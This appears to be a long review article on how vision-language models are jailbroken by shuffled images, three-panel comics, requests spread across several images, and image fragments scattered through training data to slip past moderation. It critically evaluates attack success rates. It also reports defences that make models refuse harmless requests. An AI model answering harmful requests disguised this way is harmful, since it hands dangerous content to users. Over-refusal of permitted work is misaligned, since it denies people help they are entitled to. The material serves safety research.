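Developers report further progress on harmful requests in general. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles difficult harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer unnecessary refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 rarely gives harmful answers to single harmful requests and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. Neither claim distinguishes typed requests from requests rendered as images, and none of the comparisons above includes GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4.

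## What happens when a picture is cut up and rearranged

People can usually tell what a photograph shows even when its four quarters are in the wrong order. Vision-language models often can too, but they may have learned to refuse mainly from intact pictures and ordinary sentences. A model might therefore understand a harmful request with a rearranged picture and answer it, because the request doesn't resemble anything the model learned to refuse. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, call this gap between understanding and safety "shuffle inconsistency". Their idea that models can still understand shuffled inputs came partly from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), which found that models could still match images with captions fairly well when the words or image pieces were out of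 order.

### Two curves

The earlier formula for the attack success rate of rendered requests applies here too, except that comprehension (U) and refusal (R) now depend on n, the number of pieces:

A(n) = U(n) × [1 − R(n)]

Both U and R should fall as the pieces multiply. In this invented example, refusal falls early and comprehension falls late:

| Pieces | Understood (U) | Refused if understood (R) | Answered (A) |
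|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 16 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 64 | 10% | 30% | 7% |

When the picture is cut into four pieces, comprehension falls by a tenth, but the share of understood requests that the model answers quadruples, so it gives more harmful answers. With many more pieces, comprehension is too low for the model to answer. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the success rate peaks at a moderate number of pieces. If cutting up the picture had no effect on R, the success rate could only fall.

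### How much a model still understands

Shuffling small pieces of an image destroys more context than shuffling large ones. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. If the image is cut into quarters, each piece contains 12 by 12 patches, and 100 of these 144 keep all eight of their neighbours after a shuffle. If it is cut into 64 pieces, each contains 3 by 3 patches, and only the middle one keeps all its neighbours.

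*What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) measured the loss on 2,000 pictures from Caltech101, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. CLIP had to choose among 102 labels, so guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

| Shuffled pieces | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (224 × 224 pixels) | 89.65% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 78.60% |
| 32 × 32 pixels (49 pieces) | 61.40% |
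| 16 × 16 pixels (196 pieces) | 33.90% |

Shuffling also creates visible seams, which might confuse a model by themselves. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested this in image classifiers by drawing the seams onto unshuffled pictures. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than the drawn seams did, so the seams alone do not explain the loss. Zhao and colleagues did not run this control for refusal.

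Models are poor at reassembling a cut-up picture, but they do not need to reassemble it to name an object in it. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) found that without special training, even strong commercial models did no better than chance at ordering the two halves of a picture. In *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 9.5% of four-piece puzzles, compared with about 4% expected by chance. A model that answers a question about a shuffled picture has therefore probably recognised things in the pieces without reconstructing the scene. That may be enough when the picture only supplies an object for the request, but not when the meaning depends on who is doing what to whom.

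In some images, the arrangement of the pieces determines what the picture shows. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 vision models on pairs of images built from the same pieces but arranged to show different objects. The encoders DINOv2, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2 were among the best at using the arrangement. A model should respond differently to the two images in such a pair, so a changed response to a shuffled picture isn't always a fault.

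Training can also move the comprehension curve. In *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 118,000 photographs cut into nine shuffled pieces. The model received a reward of 1 for recovering the whole order. If the order was only partly correct, the reward was 0.2 times the share of pieces placed correctly. The model became better at fine detail and spatial relations in ordinary images. Such training teaches a model to understand rearranged pictures without teaching it to refuse harmful ones, so it could widen the gap between the curves. Their benchmarks for this model did not test refusal.

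### Shuffled pictures and harmful answers

Zhao and colleagues tested four models on the illegal-activity requests in MM-SafetyBench. They cut each picture into four blocks and shuffled them. ChatGPT-3.5 then scored the replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and fully responsive to the request).

| Model | Rise in average harmfulness score after image shuffling |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 |
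| GPT-4o | 0.62 |
| InternVL-2 | 0.52 |

Shuffling the typed words instead of the picture raised the score from 2.48 to 3.32 for LLaVA-NeXT and from 1.65 to 3.38 for InternVL-2. Zhao and colleagues tried three random word orders and reported the highest score, which exaggerates the effect, because extra attempts alone make a harmful answer more likely. A fair comparison would also give the unshuffled request three attempts. They do not specify how many arrangements of each picture they tried.

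A further experiment on GPT-4o separates some of these factors. The percentages correspond to 97 requests.

| What was shuffled | Attempts per request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One | 13.40% |
| Picture and text | One | 28.87% |
| Picture only | Best of up to ten | 35.05% |
| Text only | Best of up to ten | 67.01% |
| Picture and text | Best of up to ten | 80.41% |

With a single attempt, shuffling both the text and the picture raised the number of successes from 13 to 28, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. This is the paper's clearest evidence that shuffling weakens safety, but it does not separate the picture's effect from the text's. The test that shuffled only the picture allowed more attempts than the unshuffled baseline, so retries may account for some of the increase in that test. Shuffling the text had a much larger effect than shuffling the picture.

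Extra safety training on intact inputs did not prevent the effect. VLGuard, a model fine-tuned to resist harmful image-and-text requests, answered 9.52% of the full MM-SafetyBench set in its original form and 40.77% with the best of up to ten shuffles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer rate rose from 7.50% to 47.20% on the same set, but only from 0.40% to 10.27% on HADES, another collection of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that an outside filter caught words such as "violence" in the HADES requests. Shuffling reorders words but leaves each one intact, so it would not defeat such a filter.

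None of these results measures understanding and safety separately. Zhao and colleagues use the harmfulness score as evidence of both, but a low score could mean that the model refused or that it misunderstood. Wang and colleagues later excluded misunderstood inputs from their success rates in MMJailBench, but they did not vary the arrangement of pictures. ChatGPT-3.5, the judge, was also old by 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four models in the first test.

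### Flipping, blurring and masking

Zhao and colleagues also masked parts of the pictures, blurred them, flipped them left to right, converted them to greyscale and solarised them (inverted the brighter tones). Every change raised the harmfulness score, and shuffling raised it most. The researchers suggest the other changes either remove too much of the meaning or leave the picture so close to the original that the model still refuses.

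The effect of flipping is surprising, since a mirror image of a weapon is still plainly a weapon. Almost any unfamiliar change may have affected whether these models refused. Alternatively, the measurement may have been biased towards altered pictures. If each altered picture had several attempts and the original only one, the scores would rise even if the change made no difference. Testing the original picture repeatedly would distinguish these explanations.

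### More pieces, weaker effect

Zhao and colleagues tested different numbers of pieces on GPT-4o to find the best one, again allowing up to ten attempts. They shuffled the typed words in every condition, so the row for one piece shows the effect of text shuffling alone.

| Pieces | Attack success rate | Difference from one piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.01% | – |
| 4 | 80.41% | +13.40 points |
| 9 | 72.16% | +5.15 points |
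| 16 | 68.04% | +1.03 points |
| 25 | 65.98% | −1.03 points |
| 64 | 64.94% | −2.07 points |

The peak at four pieces fits the prediction, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline after it to the model finding the picture harder to understand. But the shuffled text keeps the success rate near 65% even when the picture is in 64 pieces. The shuffled picture therefore adds at most 13 successes, out of 97 requests, to an attack that already works without it. A difference of one or two percentage points is one or two requests. A better test would leave the text unshuffled, vary only the number of pieces, and separately ask the model what each picture shows.

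### Inside the model

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same gap in the internal vectors of InternVL-2. For each layer, they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If h is the vector for one request, h̄ is the average over all requests, and u₁ and u₂ are the two main directions, the method places the request on a plot at

z = (u₁ · (h − h̄), u₂ · (h − h̄))

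The original and shuffled requests overlapped in the early layers and formed separate groups in the deeper ones. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model understands both versions but reacts to them differently.

The separation does not show that the difference is about safety. A model that only detected that the words were out of order would also produce two groups, and the plot contains no harmless requests for comparison. Plotting intact and shuffled versions of both harmful and harmless requests would test whether shuffling moves harmful requests towards harmless ones. If shuffling moved every request in the same direction regardless of content, the plot would only show that the model detects shuffling.

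A harmful picture may fail to trigger the model's safety mechanism even when it is intact. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that the connection between the vision encoder and the language model can place image vectors outside the region where that mechanism activates. In that case, shuffling would only add to an existing problem.

### Newer models and milder changes

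Later tests found a weaker effect. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared many attack methods on the same set of requests, including Zhao and colleagues' shuffling method and one that used an unshuffled picture related to the request.

| Attack success rate | Unshuffled picture | Shuffled picture and text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.14% | 6.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.87% | 3.47% |
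| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 9.27% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.22% | 16.67% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 10.41% | 8.27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.75% | 17.60% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 49.97% | 22.53% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 28.95% | 2.60% |

Shuffling was slightly more effective on three of these models and less effective on the other five, sometimes by a wide margin. The methods differ in more than arrangement, so the table does not isolate the effect of arrangement. The scoring may also understate how well shuffling works, because Jia and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it was harmful, matched the request and gave enough detail. A vague answer to a half-understood picture therefore failed. The 2025 study used a looser standard, so its rates are not directly comparable with these.

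Milder layout changes had little effect on GPT-4o. *Models as Lego Builders* (2026), a paper presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, randomly shifted, realigned or reordered the elements of structured images but kept them whole and legible. Success rates for three attack methods rose from 7.1% to 8.6%, 28.6% to 32.9% and 62.9% to 67.1%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 70 requests, in which case the attacks would have succeeded on one, three and three more requests. Each increase is small enough to be due to chance, although all three rates rose.

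The test moved elements without breaking them, so it does not refute the shuffle hypothesis, but it suggests that position alone matters little as long as everything remains readable. It is also unclear how well the earlier results carry over. Zhao and colleagues' method scored 28.6% here before the layout changes, whereas they had reported between 44.82% and 68.57% for GPT-4o on full sets of requests. Different requests and judges probably account for much of the gap.

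The pieces of a picture can also reach a model as separate images. Researchers reported in February 2026 that safety training on whole images can miss harm spread across such fragments. This harm is harder to detect than harm in a shuffled picture because each fragment may be harmless by itself. Comics and image sets divide meaning in a similar way.

### Fragments scattered over training data

Models can even connect pieces that never appear in the same training example. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, call this "visual stitching". They gave an invented code, such as "ar957", to each of 20 pictures of foods, 20 of animals and 20 of landmarks. They then cut each picture into 4, 16 or 64 pieces and fine-tuned open models on examples that each paired one piece with its picture's code. After training, they tested whether the models connected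 each code with the whole picture, or with the name of its subject, such as "pizza" or "Eiffel Tower".

For each picture, they ranked all 20 codes by the probability the model gave them, with the most probable code at rank 0. If rᵢ is the rank of the correct code for picture i, the score is

mean rank = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₀) / 20

A perfect model scores 0, and guessing averages 9.5. When the models saw the whole picture, most scored near 0, and the worst result among those with around 10 billion parameters was below 3, from Gemma 3 12B on foods cut into 64 pieces.

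Connecting the code with a name was harder, because the model had to work out what the pieces showed and then apply that knowledge without a picture. With 64 pieces, most models fell nearly to chance on foods and animals, while the Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families did better. Training on quarters worked better than training on whole pictures, perhaps because the quarters gave the model more varied examples. Telling the models where each piece belonged made the results worse.

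A few revealing pieces might explain these results, since a model can learn a cat's code from a single piece that shows most of its face. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the pieces from which a model could already identify the subject, and trained on the rest. Performance fell but stayed well above chance. During training, the models also became better at recognising which subject an ambiguous piece came from, which suggests that they were linking it to other pieces with the same code.

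This matters for developers who try to keep harmful material out of training data by checking one image at a time. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged all 20 of the sexual or violent images that Zhou and colleagues tested, but when they cut each image into 64 pieces, it flagged only 9% of the pieces. They discarded the flagged pieces, labelled the rest "safe" or "unsafe" regardless of what they showed, and fine-tuned models on them. The models then tended to apply those labels to the whole images and to written descriptions of them more often than chance. Filtering weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Larger pieces were easier for the models to connect but also easier for the filter to catch, so piece size made little difference overall.

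The danger is real but easy to overstate. Stitching appeared only at certain learning rates and fluctuated during training. A model may also rank the right answer higher and still not give it when asked. The experiments fine-tuned open models on small sets of images. An adversary who wanted to influence a developer's main training run would have to get the pieces into a far larger collection.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that moderation has to go beyond checking single examples. Grouping examples by their text would have exposed the pieces with invented codes, but it would help less with a label as common as "safe". Grouping by source might work better. If the filter flags 9% of the pieces, it catches about six of the 64 from an average image. A developer who knew that all 64 came from the same source could discard them all, although an adversary could then spread the pieces over many sources.

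## Panels, comics and sets of images

The panels of a comic, web page or scientific figure are complete pictures placed together, unlike the pieces of a shuffled photograph, which belong to one scene. A model has to find the right panel, avoid confusing it with its neighbours and sometimes combine information from several panels. Understanding a harmful request can require the same skills, so comprehension matters for safety here, as it did with shuffled pictures.

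### Finding the right panel

*Muffin or Chihuahua?* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight early models on MultipanelVQA, a set of 6,600 questions about multi-panel images. A script made most of the images by placing two to eight photographs on a blank background. For these, the researchers used only photographs that every model had interpreted correctly when shown alone, so any errors came from combining them.

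GPT-4o, the best of the eight models, answered 75.5% of the questions about these images correctly, compared with 96.0% for people. It scored 94.3% when it had to say whether any or all of the panels contained something, but only 49.0% when it had to choose the position of the panel that matched a description, where guessing would score 24.4%. Every model improved when the researchers deleted the neighbouring panels and left the relevant one in place. Then showing that panel as a full image helped most models less than deleting its neighbours had, so interference from neighbours lowered their scores more than the loss of pixels did.

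The script also allowed Fan and colleagues to vary one feature at a time. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the four best models:

| Change to the image | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid instead of a non-grid ("splash") layout | +2.7 | +4.8 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| Larger panels in the same layout | −1.6 | +2.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Plain background instead of a chessboard | +5.8 | +5.8 | +1.8 | +4.9 |
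| Captions with correct information | −0.2 | +6.9 | +0.2 | −9.8 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that larger panels generally help, but their results hardly support this. No model's score changed by more than 2 points, and three of the eight models did worse. More surprisingly, LLaVA-NeXT lost almost 10 points when the panels had accurate captions.

All eight models are now old. *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (Evans, Naiman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models, mostly the cheaper versions, on 200 synthetic scientific figures, 41% of them with several panels. It collected 33,560 answers from versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. The models could mostly count the panels, but they differed more in naming the type of chart in a panel. As the number of panels rose, Gemini and a GPT mini model set to reason at length stayed about as accurate, while the smallest GPT model and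 Claude without extended reasoning became markedly worse. Most models also misread the vertical labels on y-axes more often than the horizontal ones on x-axes.

More panels in a figure usually means smaller panels, so the study cannot separate the effect of panel number from that of panel size. None of its questions required a model to combine values from several panels. It therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that some of these newer models can find and describe one panel among many without losing much accuracy.

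### How a model keeps its place

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced how Qwen3-VL-8B does this. They showed it strips of panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and asked which letter was in a given shape, such as the star.

Suppose the star is in panel 5 of one strip and panel 2 of another. Gandikota and colleagues recorded the output of 16 attention heads at the word "star" while the model processed the first strip, then copied it into the model's run on the second strip. In 85.9% of cases, the model then gave the letter in panel 5 of the second strip. The copied activity must have carried a location, because the letter came from the second strip. Copying the same number of random heads from the same layers had this effect in at most 0.1% of cases.

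A second group of heads carries the location to the point where the model writes its answer, and a third reads the letter at that location. When several panels match, the model uses the answers it has already written to work out how far along the strip it is. Copying that information from a run that had reached panel 4 made the model continue with the next matching panel after panel 4 in about 98% of cases.

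Gandikota and colleagues report that the mechanism also works across input formats, with the model indexing six separate images much like six panels of one strip. For simple retrieval, it may therefore matter little whether pictures arrive in one file or several. They did not test harmful requests, so their results don't show whether refusal works equally well in both formats.

The meaning of some multi-panel images also depends on the order of the panels. *Order Matters* (2026) presents 1,214 Chinese memes of this kind, including comic strips, chat screenshots and comparison grids. Swapping two panels can turn such a meme into a different joke or nonsense, so a model that described every order the same way would be wrong.

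### Harmful requests in a three-panel comic

Tan and colleagues' ComicJailbreak benchmark uses a much simpler kind of comic. Two panels introduce a character and a scene, the third contains a request, and the typed prompt asks the model to complete the story. In the five templates, the character produces an article, computer code, instructions, a social media post or a speech. Tan and colleagues fitted 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics to the templates that suited each request, producing 1,167 comics.

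Most requests therefore appear in several comics, about four on average. For harmful requests, the headline result is an ensemble rate, which counts a request as a success if any of its comics produces a harmful reply:

ensemble rate = (requests with at least one harmful reply) / (all harmful requests)

A model that refuses three comics for a request but answers the fourth counts as failing on that request. This failure rate is appropriate for an adversary who can try every template, but it is not directly comparable with a single attempt in plain text, so the table also gives the result for the most effective single template. The text jailbreak is a known typed method that Tan and colleagues used as a strong comparison.

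| Attack success rate | Plain text | Text on random images | Text jailbreak | Best single comic template | Any comic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.5% | 2.0–3.0% | 12.5% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 2.0–2.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3.0% | 3.0–4.5% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.5% | 14.5–18.0% | 81.0% | 64.5% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 3.0–5.5% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
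| Kimi K2.5 | 9.2% | 5.0–5.5% | 18.5% | 73.5% | 95.0% |

The models were usually less likely to answer a request written on an unrelated image than one typed as text, which agrees with most of the later results on rendered requests. The comics made all 20 models more likely to answer than plain text did. The best single template did far better than plain text on most models, so the ensemble's extra attempts explain only part of the gap. For GPT-5.1, they account for 13 of the 32.5 points between the plain-text and ensemble rates.

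The scores for single templates appear to be percentages of all 200 harmful requests, although many requests had no comic of a given kind. Only 87 of the 1,167 comics use the code template, so it could not have scored above 43.5% even if all 87 had been harmful and had worked. Its low scores, such as 26.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, are therefore weak evidence that models are more resistant to harmful requests for code.

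### The story matters more than the drawing

Turning a request into a comic rewords it, places it in a story, makes it a completion task, and presents it as a picture. Tan and colleagues separated some of these changes by testing three open models on the reworded requests alone, then on the comics' stories as typed text, and then on the comics themselves.

| Ensemble success rate | Reworded request, no story | Story as text | Story as comic |
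|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Average | 32.2% | 83.0% | 88.3% |

All three columns count several attempts per request, so this comparison is fairer than the one with plain text. Adding the story as text raised the average by about 51 points, and drawing it added another 5, which suggests that the panels were not the main cause. For Gemma, the typed story was more effective than the drawn one. Llama is the exception, since drawing the story added 20.5 points, nearly as much as adding it as text did.

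The story may not be the main cause of this effect. Tan and colleagues also removed either the first or the second panel, which should weaken a story considerably, but the ensemble rates for the three models changed by only −2.5 to +6.0 points, and most of the changes were increases. This suggests that the request and the instruction to complete something account for most of the effect. No version kept the story but dropped that instruction, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

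The control also covers only three fairly small models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 would have answered 39% of the requests if it had received the stories as text.

### Harmless comics

Gemma 3 12B refused 28.0% of the harmless requests at least once when it received only the reworded request, and none when it received the comics. With the comics, its rate of harmful answers also rose from 43.0% to 89.0%. This pattern resembles that of Model A in the invented example near the beginning, which refused less of everything because its refusal threshold moved.

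Llama 3.2 Vision behaved differently. The comics more than doubled its harmful answers, from 39.0% to 86.0%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8.0% to 13.0%. Like Model B, it became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. With only 100 harmless requests, the five extra refusals could be due to chance, but refusals did not show the large fall that a simple shift in threshold would produce if the model had refused many harmless requests before.

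Among the commercial models, GPT-5.1 refused 9.0% of the harmless requests in plain text and 7.0% in at least one comic. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 14.0% and 11.0%. The comic figures count a request as refused if the model refused it in any of several attempts, so the refusal rate for a single comic was probably even lower.

### Defences that refuse too much

Tan and colleagues tested three defences that require no retraining. AdaShield adds a written instruction to check the image and text for harm before answering. Attack-as-Defense (AsD) combines a safety instruction with small changes to the image meant to trigger caution. In self-reflection, the model judges its own reply and rewrites it if necessary.

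The first two lowered the ensemble success rate for most models, and by more than 80% in relative terms for the two largest Qwen3-VL models. They worked less well on the Gemini models, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview remained the most vulnerable.

With this defence, the share of harmless requests that the model refused at least once rose by more than 80 percentage points for five open models. Two of the five, Gemma 3 12B and the largest Qwen3-VL instruct model, had refused none of the harmless comics before. Several smaller models apologised and declined when the request in a comic was how to introduce yourself. A defence that makes a model refuse nearly every comic will stop most harmful ones, but this is little evidence that the model can recognise harm in a comic.

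Self-reflection made at least two models refuse more harmless requests, though to a smaller degree than the other defences did. For Gemma 3 12B, it lowered the ensemble success rate from 89.0% to 13.5% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 54.0%. For Llama 3.2 Vision, success fell from 86.0% to 54.0% and refusals rose from 13.0% to 27.0%. Tan and colleagues nevertheless describe self-reflection as a gentler option that reduces attacks modestly and leaves harmless requests mostly alone.

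### When the judges are wrong

People read 1,435 replies to harmless requests and found 45 of them harmful. The automatic judges flagged 352 of the same replies. Given their false-negative rate of 0.422, mentioned earlier, they caught about 26 of the 45, so only about 7% of the replies they flagged were harmful. Many of the others probably contained words that are common in harmful text. One, for example, discussed setting up an account on an adult platform.

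On harmful requests, the judges did better, with a false-positive rate of 0.100 and a false-negative rate of 0.183. But an ensemble rate magnifies false positives, since one wrongly flagged reply is enough to count the whole request as a success. If a model gives four harmless answers to the four comics for a request, and the judges err independently on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

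1 − (1 − 0.1)⁴ = 0.34

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and judges probably make fewer of them on plain refusals. The calculation still matters most for the safest models. Some of GPT-5.1's 39% may be harmless replies that a judge misread, but errors of this size could not explain the 90% or more that Tan and colleagues found for Gemini. People labelled only a sample of the replies, so the exact correction for each model is unknown.

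### Requests spread over several images

In a comic, one panel contains the whole request. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, studied requests whose harmful meaning emerges only when a model connects two to four separate images with the typed text. Their benchmark, MIR-SafetyBench, has 2,676 cases based on 600 harmful questions, and they sorted the cases by nine relations between the images:

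| Group | Relations |
|---|---|
| Time | Stages of one event; its beginning and end |
| Space | Two scenes side by side; one thing set inside another |
| Meaning | A harmful item among similar harmless ones; fragments of one picture |
| Logic | Analogy; cause and effect; a task divided into smaller questions |

Of the 19 models Chen and colleagues tested, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the highest attack success rate, at 87.63%, and GPT-5.1 the lowest, at 15.25%. The researchers report that relations requiring abstract reasoning, such as dividing a task, tend to be more dangerous than those that depend on recognising similar things. This pattern holds for many of the open models but not for the safest models. GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to 26.18% of the cases that showed stages of an event, 10.43% of those that divided a task and 5.03% of the analogies. Analogies were the most effective relation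 against GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, with a success rate of 93.40%.

The cases that break one picture into fragments are the most similar to the split images discussed earlier. Fragmentation was not an especially effective way to hide a request from either model. GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to 8.57% of these cases and GPT-4o to 61.79%, each below the model's overall average.

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several images matters by comparing these cases with single-image versions of the same questions, made with MM-SafetyBench's method. Success rose from 19.4% with one image to 65.2% with several for GPT-4o, from 26.6% to 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 36.6% to 81.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

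The comparison favours the multi-image versions because Chen and colleagues revised each of them for up to five rounds and accepted it only after Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a harmful answer. They describe no such selection for the single-image versions. The typed text also differed between versions, and there was no text-only control that described the images in words. The comic results make that control important, because an indirect request might work about as well without any pictures.

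### Does better reasoning make models less safe?

The paper claims that models with better multi-image reasoning can be more vulnerable. Two older models built for single images had among the lower attack success rates of the open models, and reasoning versions were often more vulnerable than their ordinary counterparts. For example, attacks succeeded 74.74% of the time on the ordinary version of Kimi-VL and 78.21% of the time on the reasoning version.

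Misunderstanding explains part of this pattern. Chen and colleagues used another language model to sort the safe replies into explained refusals, unexplained refusals, evasive answers and misunderstandings. From these shares, one can estimate how often each model gave a harmful answer to a case that it had understood. If A is the attack success rate and M is the share of safe replies that were misunderstandings, the estimate is

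A / [1 − (1 − A) × M]

| Model | Attack success rate (A) | Misunderstandings among safe replies (M) | Success if understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 46.49% | 46.51% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-VL Instruct | 74.74% | 21.30% | 79.0% |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | 78.21% | 10.12% | 80.0% |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.43% | 12.88% | 83.4% |
| Skywork-R1V3-38B (reasoning) | 85.31% | 6.36% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.58% | 5.04% | 70.7% |
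| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 39.20% | 3.32% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.25% | 0.57% | 15.3% |

After accounting for comprehension, the gap between the two Kimi models shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.0, and the gap between InternVL3-38B and its reasoning counterpart, Skywork, shrinks from 3.9 to 2.7. Better comprehension therefore explains much of the first gap and some of the second. The reasoning models understood more of the requests but were about as likely as the other models to answer the ones they understood.

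LLaVA-1.5 remains well below the other open models after the correction, but its input was different. Because it accepts only one image, Chen and colleagues joined the pictures side by side, and the model shrank the result to its usual width of 336 pixels. Each picture in a set of four would have been at most 84 pixels wide. Some of its vague answers may also come from misunderstanding the pictures, even though the sorting did not label them that way.

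The most capable models do not fit the claim. GPT-5.1 misunderstood almost nothing and was by far the safest. The Gemini models became safer from 2.5 Flash (64.16%) to 2.5 Pro (50.15%) and 3 Pro Preview (39.20%), and the largest InternVL3 model was safer than both smaller ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the trade-off affects models near the limit of their abilities, while the puzzles are easy enough for stronger models to handle safety as well.

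A simpler explanation is that developers of the newest commercial models gave them more or better safety training. Explained refusals made up 87.13% of GPT-5.1's safe replies, about 70% or more for each of the three Gemini models, and at most 10.4% for any open model. If hardly any open model recognises the harm, whether a model gives a harmful answer will depend largely on how well it understands the input, and the ability to reason will look dangerous.

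Chen and colleagues' choice of cases could also produce some of the association. They included only cases that had already worked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so every request is one that a fairly small open model can understand and will answer, and models with similar training are likely to do the same. The benchmark excludes requests that this model refused but a weaker or stronger one would have answered.

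Chen and colleagues looked for further evidence inside four open models. They measured attention entropy, which is high when a token spreads its attention over many others and low when it concentrates on a few:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j. Equal attention to four tokens gives H = log 4, or about 1.39, and attention to a single token gives 0. With several images, harmful replies had lower entropy on average than safe ones, but there was no clear pattern with a single image. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models concentrate on solving the puzzle and have too little capacity left for safety.

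They call this evidence correlational, and it has other possible explanations. A detailed plan and an evasive answer are different kinds of text, so a model may distribute its attention differently while writing them. Reply length may also contribute, because a token late in a long reply has more tokens to attend to. In the multi-image test of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, safe replies averaged 811 tokens and harmful ones 639. Length cannot explain the result for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, whose two averages were almost identical.

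To test causation, researchers could improve one model's multi-image reasoning without changing its safety training, then measure refusal before and after on cases that no other model had selected. They could use the jigsaw training described in the previous section. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the more limited claim that a model which rarely recognises this kind of harm becomes more dangerous as it understands more of the requests.

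### The same twelve pictures in four grids

None of these benchmarks changes only the arrangement of the images. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly an attack paper, does this in a small test in an appendix. The paper places the same twelve sub-images in grids of four different shapes and gives them to three Qwen3-VL models with 750 harmful requests.

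| Attack success rate, by columns × rows | 4 × 3 | 6 × 2 | 3 × 4 | 2 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.1% | 44.7% | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.7% | 52.0% | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.6% | 55.9% | 57.6% | 55.7% |

The largest difference is 4.8 points, for the smallest model, and no shape is consistently the most or least effective. With 750 requests, differences of this size can arise by chance. This agrees with the CVPR test on GPT-4o, in which rearranging the elements of an image while keeping them legible had little effect.

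The typed prompt named the sub-images to read, so the models did not have to work out from the layout which ones mattered. The researchers give this as the likely reason for the similar results. A harder version would leave out those directions and add harmless requests to the same grids.

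## How a blank image, or an image's place in the prompt, changes refusal

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's refusals depend only on what an input means by attaching a plain white canvas of 1,024 by 768 pixels to requests that never mention an image. The canvas has no words, panels or fragments to arrange, so attaching it would not change refusals if they depended only on meaning.

The study tested 17 open models. Five of these have a reasoning mode that can be on or off, which makes 22 settings. The requests came from OR-Bench, a public collection. Of these requests, 655 are harmful and 1,319 are harmless but sound risky, such as a question about inventing an online persona for a prank. Each model answered every request with and without the canvas, and another model, Gemma 4 31B, judged which replies were refusals. The canvas clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17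 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7.

### Separation and threshold

These counts rest on two quantities from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. A small correction keeps both away from exactly 0 and 1:

H = (harmful requests refused + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1)

F = (harmless requests refused + 0.5) / (harmless requests + 1)

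The function z then converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. On this scale, moving from 97% to 98.5% counts as much as moving from 50% to 61%, which allows for the fact that a model already refusing nearly everything has little room to refuse more. The separation d′ and the refusal threshold c are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

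A higher d′ means that the model's refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more overall. To make positive numbers mean "stricter", Zhang and colleagues report the shift as

shift = −(c with image − c with text only)

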